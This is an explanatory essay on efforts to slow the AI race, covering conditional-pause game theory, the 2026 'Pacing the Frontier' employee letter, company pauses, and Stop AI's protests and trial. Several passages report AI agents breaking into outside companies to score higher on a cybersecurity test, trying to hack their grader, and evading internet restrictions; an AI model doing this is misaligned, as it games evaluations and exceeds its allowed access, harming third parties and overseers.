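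The AI Futures Project has looked for ways to punish a superpower without killing anyone. The United States and China could each hold a kill switch for the other's new chips. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, so that either could destroy the other's data centres without attacking its territory. MIRI mentions similar options but leaves them out of its draft. If these measures worked, they would reduce the danger of a wider war, but American companies would have to spend billions of dollars on data centres that China was allowed to destroy.

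## Can people inside the AI companies slow the race?

AI companies could stop training frontier models tomorrow, whereas governments may take years to negotiate a treaty. Several company leaders say AI is advancing too fast but keep building it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the usual explanation: a company that slowed down alone would risk losing to the others.

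### Why nobody wants to stop first

Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to pause or race. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for each company, with A's first.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both companies prefer a joint pause (3 each) to a race (1 each). But A does better by racing, whatever B does. If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. The same is true of B, so both race. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

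With a conditional pause, each company can also promise to stop if the other stops. If only A makes the promise, both companies race and A gets 1, as it would have anyway. If both make it, both pause and get 3. A therefore loses nothing by promising, as long as it can tell whether B has stopped.

If A can't tell whether B has paused, B may promise to pause and then train in secret. B gets 4 if A never finds out, but only 1 if A finds out early and starts racing again. If the chance of discovery is p, B gets 4 − 3p on average by cheating and 3 by keeping the promise. So B has no reason to cheat if A would discover it at least one time in three. A would need to detect cheating more reliably if B had more to gain from it. For example, if winning the race alone were worth 10, A would have to discover cheating at least seven times in nine.

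The temptation to break a promise to stop also depends on what company leaders believe. As in Grace's game, a leader who thought the winner of the race would probably die too would keep the promise even if nobody were watching, but would still want proof that the rival had stopped.

Stop the AI Race asks company heads to promise a conditional pause. About 200 people joined its march in San Francisco in March 2026, according to its founder, Michaël Trazzi. The demand suits a march on company offices because a chief executive can make this promise without waiting for a law.

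The real race has more than two companies, however, and the group's wording requires every major one to stop, so a single refusal would release all the others. In *Same Song, New Ticker*, Tech Trenches says it made this objection in June to a similar pledge from Anthropic, "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". A promise that took effect once the three leading companies had signed would be harder to block, but those three would need to be so far ahead that nobody could overtake them during the pause.

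*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, would instead have developers pause when tests reveal dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies building AGI should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Companies may find this easier to accept because they can agree to it before they think the danger has arrived. But they would have an incentive to interpret their own test results generously, so outsiders would need to check the tests as well as whether companies had paused.

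### What the employees' letter asked for

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warn that the companies may be close to automating AI research, after which AI could improve faster than anyone can understand or control. They say competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the American government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

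akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatories. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. By early August the total was 1,324, according to Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi reproduces an estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed the letter by the first evening. Support was much stronger among senior people. Fortune (2026) lists Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories.

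OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that supplied most of the names, both endorsed the statement, so their employees were hardly defying them by signing it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped with the wording. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names, apparently because they saw some risk in signing publicly.

In the letter, the signers ask for the means to slow down, without taking a position on whether anyone should use them. This resembles MIRI's idea of an "off switch" that governments could build before agreeing to a halt. People with very different views could therefore sign. One OpenAI employee who signed opposes stopping AI and promised to fight a permanent pause. Another, Micah Carroll, thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. When asked whether he would discuss "deceleration"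 with the White House, Altman said he wouldn't use that word but had talked about the need to "pace" AI, according to thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*.

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, thought the letter far too mild. He complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or the end of humanity, and that better security would be useless against a superintelligence that kept improving itself. thezvi defended the vagueness, arguing that fewer people would have signed a blunter letter. That is probably true, but the vagueness also means a government could pay for research into monitoring tools and say it had done what the employees wanted, without slowing anything down.

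### Amodei's three steps

In a letter in early September, the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI urged the companies to coordinate, which they thought was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). A week later, Siddiqui (2026) reported that OpenAI's Altman had, at a staff meeting, raised the idea of a voluntary joint pause.

Amodei published his own plan that weekend in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He now believed development should slow down, because AI had begun to speed up its own development, a process known as *recursive self-improvement*, and OpenAI's agents had attacked outside companies. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents might be able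 to take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps.

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

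Anthropic promised to take the first step regardless of what its rivals did. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Evaluators working inside a company could do much of the verification that a conditional pause needs, because they would be more likely than outsiders to notice a secret training run. But Amodei stressed that pacing "does not mean halting model training". The evaluators would check whether a company had taken enough precautions, and would verify a pause only if the companies agreed to one.

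Competition law is an obstacle to the second step, because it often forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would need government support. The third step is harder still, because he also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. China would have to cooperate on safety with people who were openly trying to keep it behind. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described his proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

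Altman agreed about the pace of development and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and said that Meta had delayed a model on its own over safety concerns. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

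Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk did not expect research to slow and suggested that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about recursive self-improvement, because a company can use a model to build its successor without releasing it.

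Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already written that the strongest argument for training smarter models quickly is that people will need powerful AI to defend themselves against other AI (quoted in Willison, 2026). He also warned that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. The argument makes it hard for any company to stop, since each can cite the others' models as the danger.

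### What the companies have paused

In February 2026, seven months before Amodei's essay, Anthropic removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. That pledge had applied regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic then said its decision to pause would depend partly on its lead over them.

That summer, the companies had more immediate reasons to stop. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July also broke into a second company, Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Amodei, they even tried to hack the system grading them. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests.

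| Period in 2026 | Company | What it held back | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Release of Claude Mythos | About four months |
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks; its largest planned run resumed on 28 August |
| Summer | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and its riskier training | Several weeks for the training |
| From September | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | Unclear whether it had ended by December |
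| From November | Anthropic | First stage of training for its next frontier model | At least six weeks, until January |
| From November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it can detect misuse better |

Heath (2026) says in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI also moved resources into safety work in August. Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs Emerging* that the company slowed the release of new models.

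The September pause followed further escapes. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* describes an agent that got around its internet restrictions, reached a public chatbot and caused a leak of users' images. OpenAI's agents had also entered government websites without permission. OpenAI later said that this pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026).

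These pauses show that a leading company can stop some of its most important work for weeks and survive. They are weaker evidence that it would stop for the sake of a joint pause. A company whose agents have just broken into somebody else's computers has to fix its own systems and may face lawsuits, so it would have good reason to stop even if it had no competitors.

By Amodei's account, no incident caused Anthropic's November delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* reports that the company used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security problems. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continued, so Anthropic will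 probably recover part of the lost time.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google did not wait and released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) points out. Anthropic also kept selling new products, and it released two models on 9 November, before it paused general releases. In the payoff table, a company that pauses while its rival races loses 1 point. Anthropic probably lost only a fraction of that, because its pause was short and partial.

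Anthropic told prospective investors in October that it had put off training a new model for more than a month. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule, and Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't confirm the delay. But the investor document, which Tech Trenches also reports, is the best evidence that the delay was real, because false statements in such a document can have legal consequences.

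The evaluators could eventually answer such doubts. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, agreed in October to assess Anthropic, and reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

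### A waiting period of 14 days

On 30 November Anthropic also announced a limit on recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, a period that could be extended.

Häggström, who wants development to stop, found the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). He supposes there might be six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely dangerous AI. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

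Even the longer wait might gain less time than that, because researchers could keep using the previous model meanwhile and might need several weeks to test the new one anyway. The exemption for safety research could also be hard to police, since a technique that makes a model easier to control often makes it more useful too.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for legislation: the waiting period, risk assessments, independent testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, and wider control over the pace of the frontier. OpenAI published its own proposals a few hours later. It suggested limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, which could rise as safety methods improved, and wanted companies to prove that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold.

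OpenAI would set these thresholds mainly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture some of what models gain by reasoning step by step. OpenAI also proposed no way to enforce the limits. A rival would have to trust OpenAI's own figures, which is the problem a conditional pause was supposed to solve.

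### What employees can do by themselves

Employees have power because they are hard to replace. Reis (2025) notes in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* that demand for AI researchers exceeds supply, which strengthens their bargaining position, and that a shared culture has helped them organise. Amodei describes a milder form of the same power. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

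AI workers won their best-known victory in 2018, when Google gave up Project Maven, a military contract. In 2021, Google and Amazon employees published an anonymous letter against a contract with Israel. Reis does not report that either company gave in, and cites signs that resistance to military work has since weakened.

A halt would be a much larger concession than dropping Maven was. Anthropic and OpenAI exist to build frontier models, and their investors have paid for the next one. If campaigns do better when the institution has an acceptable alternative, as Pi and colleagues found, Google's employees might be more likely to win a long pause than Anthropic's, because Google has other products to rely on.

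Employees have also had to fight for the right to speak. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from warning the public, according to The Hill. They asked the companies to drop such agreements, allow open criticism, create an anonymous way to report dangers, and not punish anyone who spoke up, Engadget reported. The 2026 letter drew more than a thousand signatures, probably because alarm had grown, but also because it made a request to the government with two employers' approval, while the 2024 letter made demands of employers.

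Resignations seem to influence the companies mainly through publicity. Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July letter, left Anthropic in September, and his departure coincided with a surge of volunteers for PauseAI. Alberto thinks Coxon's resignation brought fears about AI safety into the mainstream. Siddiqui lists resignations and former researchers' warnings among the events that preceded Altman's talk of a joint pause.

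A collective refusal to work would put more direct pressure on a company. OpenAI's lead for the systems that run the first stage of training signed "Pacing the Frontier", and that team could probably delay a new model by refusing to work. Recruiters and salespeople, who could not cause such a delay, also signed. Signing did not commit any of them to stop working.

An employee who quits alone faces much the same problem as a company that pauses alone. The employee gives up a salary and perhaps valuable shares, and the employer hires a replacement. A conditional promise could help here too. Researchers could agree to stop work on the next model once half of their team had signed, and an outsider could keep the names secret until then, as Max Tegmark offered to do for his petition. At its September march, Stop the AI Race asked employees to quit without any such condition, although it does not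 ask their employers to pause before other companies do.

### Leverage or self-interest?

Many people suspect that the companies talk about pacing for their own benefit. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed to slow the race down. A joint slowdown could preserve Anthropic's lead.

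The sale took place on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News. Amodei's second essay came out eleven days later, and the shares rose about 7% that morning. Tech Trenches concludes that investors did not regard the delay as a cost, but admits that index funds also had to buy the shares that day.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects that strict rules suit companies that can afford large legal teams, help write the rules and then keep newcomers out. He also asks who would control the officials with the power to switch AI off.

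The details of Amodei's proposals fit this suspicion only partly. Small start-ups do not train frontier models, so the waiting period would not affect them. If Congress copied the wording of Anthropic's own rule, only models that advance the frontier would have to wait, and a company that was behind could use the time to catch up. Amodei also opposes a federal law that would stop states from passing stricter ones, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they negligently cause. A company that wanted a law mainly for protection would probably ask for the opposite. However, restrictions on chip exports to China do protect American companies from competition, and Anthropic would benefit as much as any of them.

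Either sincere concern or self-interest could explain most of what the companies have done. The stronger evidence of insiders' influence is that OpenAI and Anthropic have let in outside evaluators and delayed some of their own work, though no federal law required it. But the race continues, and these concessions to safety fall well short of what Stop the AI Race wants.

The companies might not accept a joint pause even if someone could verify it. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons is that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, which would not apply if those states paused too. His other reasons, AI's benefits and his belief that people can build it safely, would still apply. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause by everyone. The payoff table has each company preferring a joint pause to a race. If Amodei would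 not support such a pause, the table is wrong about Anthropic, and better inspection would not persuade him to sign Trazzi's pledge.

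## What do blockades and hunger strikes aim to achieve?

Stop the AI Race and Stop AI both protest outside AI companies' San Francisco offices. Stop the AI Race asks the companies' chief executives to sign a pledge, while Stop AI has chained the office doors shut. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024, after PauseAI's leaders refused to allow illegal protests. A Stop AI press release (2025) also lists Derek Allen as a founder. Transformer traces the group to an informal "No AGI" hashtag on social media.

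Stop AI's founders wanted every country to ban AGI permanently. More recently the group has described its aim, for example in its Bluesky profile, as a permanent global ban on superintelligence, though in 2026 its members were still calling for an end to work on both AGI and superintelligence. Stop AI's written proposal would also break up every company devoted to general-purpose AI and track computer hardware as strictly as the materials for nuclear weapons. It would create a federal agency to protect Americans from AI, and everyone who worked there would have to believe that controlling a superhuman machine is impossible. This requirement would exclude anyone who thinks the problem is merely unsolved, including many people who want a halt.

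### How Stop AI expects lawbreaking to win a ban

Stop AI hopes to draw 3.5% of the population into peaceful protest, which would be about 12 million people in the United States. The percentage comes from research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth on campaigns to overthrow governments. Stop AI says it cites the research only to show how powerful peaceful protest can be. It argues that a few people protesting outside an office could attract millions through a combination of personal sacrifice, arrests and trials.

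Activists use blockades and hunger strikes partly to show that they are sincere. Company leaders have warned of extinction while raising billions of dollars, so a sceptic may take their warnings for advertising. That suspicion is harder to apply to someone who goes to jail or stops eating, because they have nothing to sell. Arrests also attract journalists. In KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*, an activist claims that blocking OpenAI's doors had "gotten attention around the world". Finally, a trial makes a jury listen to the activists' argument. Stop AI boasted that its trial would be the first in history where ordinary people were asked about the threat of extinction from AI, according to Morgan.

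Before a sit-in on 21 October 2024, one of the organisers described the plan in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*. Members would block OpenAI's gate, accept arrest, and return each time they were released, until a court kept them in custody. At trial they would plead *necessity*, the defence that someone broke the law in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. The organiser hoped that if they won, they might be able to block AI offices and data centres "to our heart's content".

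An acquittal would not have given them that freedom, because another jury could have convicted them for the next blockade. But prosecutors might have been more reluctant to bring charges, and the publicity would have been enormous.

Stop AI also points to Just Stop Oil, a British group that blocked roads to demand an end to new oil and gas licences, and credits the blockades with winning that demand. But the Labour Party had promised the policy before it took office in 2024, so it is hard to tell how much the protests contributed.

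The October post was partly an attempt to fix Stop AI's press release, which put the chance that AGI would cause human extinction above 99%. The organiser defended that number as a long-term estimate but thought the release's idea of "AGI in a year" made no sense. A reader warned that the 99% figure would make the group easy to dismiss as cranks, since very few experts believe it. Someone else replied that the public seldom checks what experts think, and that other activist groups had done well while disagreeing with experts. That may be true of recruiting supporters, but in court a jury would have to consider whether the fear was reasonable.

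### Blocking the doors

On Saturday, 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. OpenAI called the police. Officers told the protesters that they were on private property but could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING WITH BUSINESS AFTER CHAINING DOORS* (2026). The protesters refused, and the police cut the chain and cited them. The blockade probably kept few people from their work because it took place on a weekend.

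Stop AI claims in its proposal that a small group could "very easily" stop AGI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. Suppose each blockade takes three people, and the police clear it and arrest them the same day. Keeping one OpenAI office shut for 250 working days would then lead to 750 arrests. If the group had 20 active members, each would be arrested about 38 times a year. If each arrest led to a week in jail, they would spend more than eight months of the year locked up. Meanwhile, OpenAI's employees would work from home and the computers in its data centres would keep running.

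The organiser's post is more realistic, describing a small blockade as "a thorn in OpenAI's side" that attracts public attention and saying that stopping AI would take many communities acting together. On that view, how many people hear about a blockade matters more than how long it lasts.

In a similar protest on 10 August 2026, 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for about two hours before they were arrested (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*).

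### The hunger strikes

Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters on 1 September 2025. Morgan reports that he had left Stop AI in August after internal disputes, though many people associate the hunger strike with the group. He was appearing with its members again by the time one of them went on trial in 2026.

He called on Anthropic's managers, directors and employees to stop immediately and to help repair the harm they had already done. He delivered a letter to Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and wanted Amodei to meet him, acknowledge the danger and call for an end to the technology's development, but Amodei never replied. Wilkins, in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*, quotes him as saying that the companies were "consciously endangering my life, my family's life, all of our lives". He lived on water, vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days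 and ended the strike because, he said, his body was beginning to shut down.

Michaël Trazzi, who later founded Stop the AI Race, began a fast outside Google DeepMind's London office a few days after Reichstadter began his. In his statement, *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind*, he asked everyone at the company to do all they could to stop the race to AGI. Particle.news' *Hunger Strikes at Anthropic and DeepMind Push for Coordinated Pause* reports that he also wanted Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to promise not to release new frontier models if rival companies promised the same. DeepMind did not respond either.

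Trazzi fasted for a week at most. Particle.news reported that he was on his fourth day when Reichstadter had gone about a week without food, so he probably started around 5 September. According to The San Francisco Standard (2025), he announced on Thursday 11 September that he had fainted and was stopping on the advice of two doctors. The same article implies that he started a day or two later than Particle.news's report suggests, so he may have fasted for only four or five days. Denys Sheremet, who had joined him outside DeepMind, planned to continue.

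Trazzi's request, an early form of the conditional pause, was easier to grant than Reichstadter's. But it covered only releases, so DeepMind could have kept the promise while training more powerful models in private. The pledge Trazzi's group now asks for also covers development.

A hunger strike puts the most pressure on an opponent whom the public would blame for the striker's death, such as a government holding the striker in prison. Anthropic had no such responsibility for Reichstadter, who could have gone home and eaten at any time. If Amodei had met him, others might have started fasting to get a meeting. The companies could ignore the strikes fairly safely, and the strikers got only publicity, with articles in Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge.

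The fasts showed that the strikers were sincere, but Reichstadter had made similar sacrifices for other causes. In 2022 he fasted for two weeks over climate change, then spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. Someone who knows this may admire his courage but learn little from his fast about how dangerous AI is.

### Quarrels with other people who fear AI

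Stop AI has also confronted people who share its fear of advanced AI. In February 2025, one of its protesters climbed on stage at an effective altruism conference and called the speaker, Neil Buddy Shah, a "fucking murderer". Shah runs a health charity and chairs Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its public mission. In April, a protester shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio. The group has even criticised Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI on social media.

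Stop AI believes nobody can ever make AGI safe. If so, safety researchers only give the companies respectability. This explains the attack on Shah better than it explains the other two. Bengio helped with the 2023 letter asking for a pause, and people who see someone shout at him may conclude that those who fear AI can't agree among themselves.

Émile Torres, a leading critic of the AI safety community and of effective altruism, which Torres has called "sort of a cult", is one of Stop AI's most prominent supporters. Torres appeared on the first episode of the group's podcast and posted a photo in a "Stop AI" T-shirt. In 2025 Torres also warned that people in the safety community might start to talk about using force to prevent AGI, and mostly blamed Yudkowsky's writing. That November, Stop AI accused one of its founders, Kirchner, of renouncing nonviolence. Torres joined in denouncing Kirchner,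 who has since disappeared.

The hostility has limits. David Krueger of Evitable has spoken at a Stop AI press conference and urged people to take direct, nonviolent action. Stop AI's press coordinator describes the two groups as loosely affiliated. When a member of Stop AI went on trial, her expert witness was Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who, like Bengio, had helped with that letter.

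### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

Wynd Kaufmyn was 67 or 68 when she sat down in front of OpenAI's chained door. She taught engineering at City College of San Francisco for 40 years, and had already spent short periods in jail over causes that included nuclear disarmament and Palestine. One of her reasons for the protest was a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the worst outcome of AI would be "lights out for all of us".

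Prosecutors charged Kaufmyn, Reichstadter and Kirchner with misdemeanours. *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (Levy, 2025) reports that a November 2025 hearing ended with a new trial date of 5 December. The court then postponed the trial again. Around that time, police booked Reichstadter for allegedly breaking an order to stay away from OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Protest Leader Jailed as Stop AI Trial Delayed in San Francisco* (Particle.news).

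The defence wanted Altman to testify, so in November 2025 an investigator from the public defender's office walked on stage while he was speaking in San Francisco and handed him a subpoena. Stop AI claimed credit, and the scene made national news. A judge cancelled the subpoena in December. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that Kaufmyn still hoped to get a new one when she went on trial in 2026, the first member of the group to be tried in San Francisco.

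Russell testified about how difficult it would be to guarantee the safety of future systems, and argued that companies should have to provide rigorous guarantees before developing more capable systems, as IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* reports. He also said that Kaufmyn "stood up for her beliefs and is being punished". NDTV presents this as part of his testimony, but he probably said it to reporters later, since nobody had punished her yet when he testified.

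Stop AI achieved one of its aims when a jury heard Russell, a leading scientist, explain why AI might be dangerous. Courts do not always allow such testimony. In April 2026, the federal judge in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI barred Russell from testifying about extinction, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). Musk's case was about how OpenAI was run, whereas Kaufmyn's defence depended on the danger of AI.

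The jury still found her guilty of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot, prosecutors announced on 9 June. Judge Michael Begert then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of "first amendment issues", her lawyer told Gazetteer SF in *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. The First Amendment protects free speech and assembly. Several reports still listed the dismissed charge among the reasons she was jailed.

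Kaufmyn faced up to a year in jail. Begert sentenced her to 14 days, of which she had to serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She could work off her fines and fees with 128 hours of community service, and she entered jail on 14 August. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to challenge the stay-away order, but reports of the jailing mention no appeal against the conviction and no trial of Reichstadter.

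### Why the necessity defence failed

California's standard instructions to jurors, in the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025), list six things that a defendant must prove. Applied to Kaufmyn, they were:

1. She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else.
2. She had no adequate legal alternative.
3. Her act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided.
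4. She actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm.
5. A reasonable person would have believed this too.
6. She had not substantially contributed to the emergency.

A defendant who pleads necessity has to show only that each of these points is more likely true than not. This is a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that prosecutors must meet, but the defense fails if even one point isn't proven. Juries don't explain their verdicts, so the public doesn't know which points Kaufmyn failed to prove.

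She probably had no trouble showing that she hadn't contributed to the emergency, since she was a retired teacher who had never worked for an AI company. The danger she created was also small compared with human extinction, although a chained door could trap people in a fire, and Brooke Jenkins, the district attorney, accused the protesters of endangering public safety.

Nobody seems to doubt that she fears AI, but the law required her to believe that chaining the door was necessary to prevent the harm. That was a little harder to prove, because she and her colleagues mostly described their actions as a way to get attention. She could answer that attention was the first step towards a ban, and that without a ban everyone might die.

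Showing an emergency was a more serious problem. California courts have described the harm as a "significant and imminent evil", in a passage quoted in Alexi's *What is the test for the defense of necessity?*. Extinction would be significant, but few people in February 2025 thought that OpenAI's models were about to cause it. Stop AI had anticipated this difficulty, and its organiser wrote in 2024 that members would testify about harms already happening, as well as extinction. Kaufmyn later blamed AI for surveillance, lost jobs and suicides. These harms are more immediate, but closing one office entrance for part of a Saturday would not have prevented them.

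The necessity defence works better when breaking the law directly prevents the harm. A California court held that a homeless man could argue necessity after he slept illegally in a public park. He had nowhere else to go, and sleeping there directly met his need for sleep.

Kaufmyn's case was probably weakest on whether she had legal alternatives. The police had offered her one, a sidewalk a few feet away. She could also have lobbied legislators, as ControlAI was doing in Britain at the time. According to Lexplug's *People v. Miceli*, a court refused to let a jury consider a necessity defense, partly because the defendant had not shown that going to the police would have been useless. Kaufmyn could reply that lawful campaigners had spent two years asking for a pause without getting one. That shows the legal methods were slow, but a jury might still have thought them adequate, particularly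 if it expected superintelligence to take several more years.

Russell's testimony did more to show that a reasonable person could fear AI than to show that a reasonable person would chain a door. A juror could accept everything he said about the danger and still convict Kaufmyn. She was surprised to lose after he testified, and said the verdict made her "disappointed in humans".

### What the publicity was worth

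Stop AI held a press conference on the morning Kaufmyn's trial began. About 20 members came, but Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet there. Kaufmyn thought many people were watching online, and explained that the court had told her only the Thursday before that she had to appear. CBS News did report the verdict, in *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco*.

News outlets in India, Israel (ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026)) and the Arab world (Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026)) covered her jailing in August. She said from jail in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity* that the companies' systems might eventually "kill all of us". NDTV and IBTimes UK both relied on a Guardian report, so fewer journalists looked into the case themselves than the number of articles suggests.

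Most of these stories emphasised that Kaufmyn was the first person jailed for protesting against AI, and many gave her age. The second person to go to jail will be less newsworthy. Kaufmyn may not have been the first person jailed, because the police had already booked Reichstadter over the stay-away order, but she seems to have been the first to serve a sentence. Krueger suggested that history might remember her as "the Rosa Parks of AI risk", a comparison she played down because her sentence was so short.

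Her jailing also probably drew more press coverage than it would have a year earlier. Between her conviction and her jailing, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and employees of the AI companies published their "Pacing the Frontier" letter. Several reports mentioned the letter, and Kaufmyn said she was starting to feel vindicated.

For this, Kaufmyn spent a week in jail and Reichstadter damaged his health for a month. Stop AI also attracts suspicion when other people commit violence. After an attempted firebombing of Altman's home in April 2026, which the group condemned, Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) noted renewed scrutiny of the group's actions against OpenAI.

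The publicity has not made Stop AI large. About 20 people came to City Hall when the group announced Kaufmyn's sentence, roughly as many as at the start of her trial, though her jailing had not yet made news abroad. In Charles Tilly's terms, the group has shown strong commitment but hardly any numbers, and its plan needs millions of people.

Stop AI has also begun to seek help from local politicians. Kaufmyn said its members started demonstrating outside City Hall even before the judge barred her from OpenAI's offices, because legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies". She hopes to win over all of San Francisco's supervisors, starting with the board's president, Rafael Mandelman, whom she knows from City College. The supervisors could make it harder for the companies to operate in San Francisco or declare their support for a ban, but their laws don't apply outside the city.

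## Do radical acts help or harm the wider cause?

On 2 December 2026, Elliot Callender, 22, was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. Few campaigns go that far. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, sees a gap between how urgent campaigns say the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures.

People who want a halt disagree about whether radical acts would help. Maxime Fournes of PauseAI expects direct action to discredit the cause, but in Bill Moyer's theory every movement needs rebels. The answer probably depends on the act. A march or a hunger strike is usually lawful. Chaining OpenAI's door, for which Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail, is illegal but nonviolent. Assault and arson are violent, and both PauseAI and Stop AI forbid violence. Public discussion often confuses these kinds of act. Fortune's report on an attempted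 firebombing also described Stop AI's protests against OpenAI and a hunger strike, and a hurried reader could take them all for stages of one campaign.

### The disappearance of Sam Kirchner

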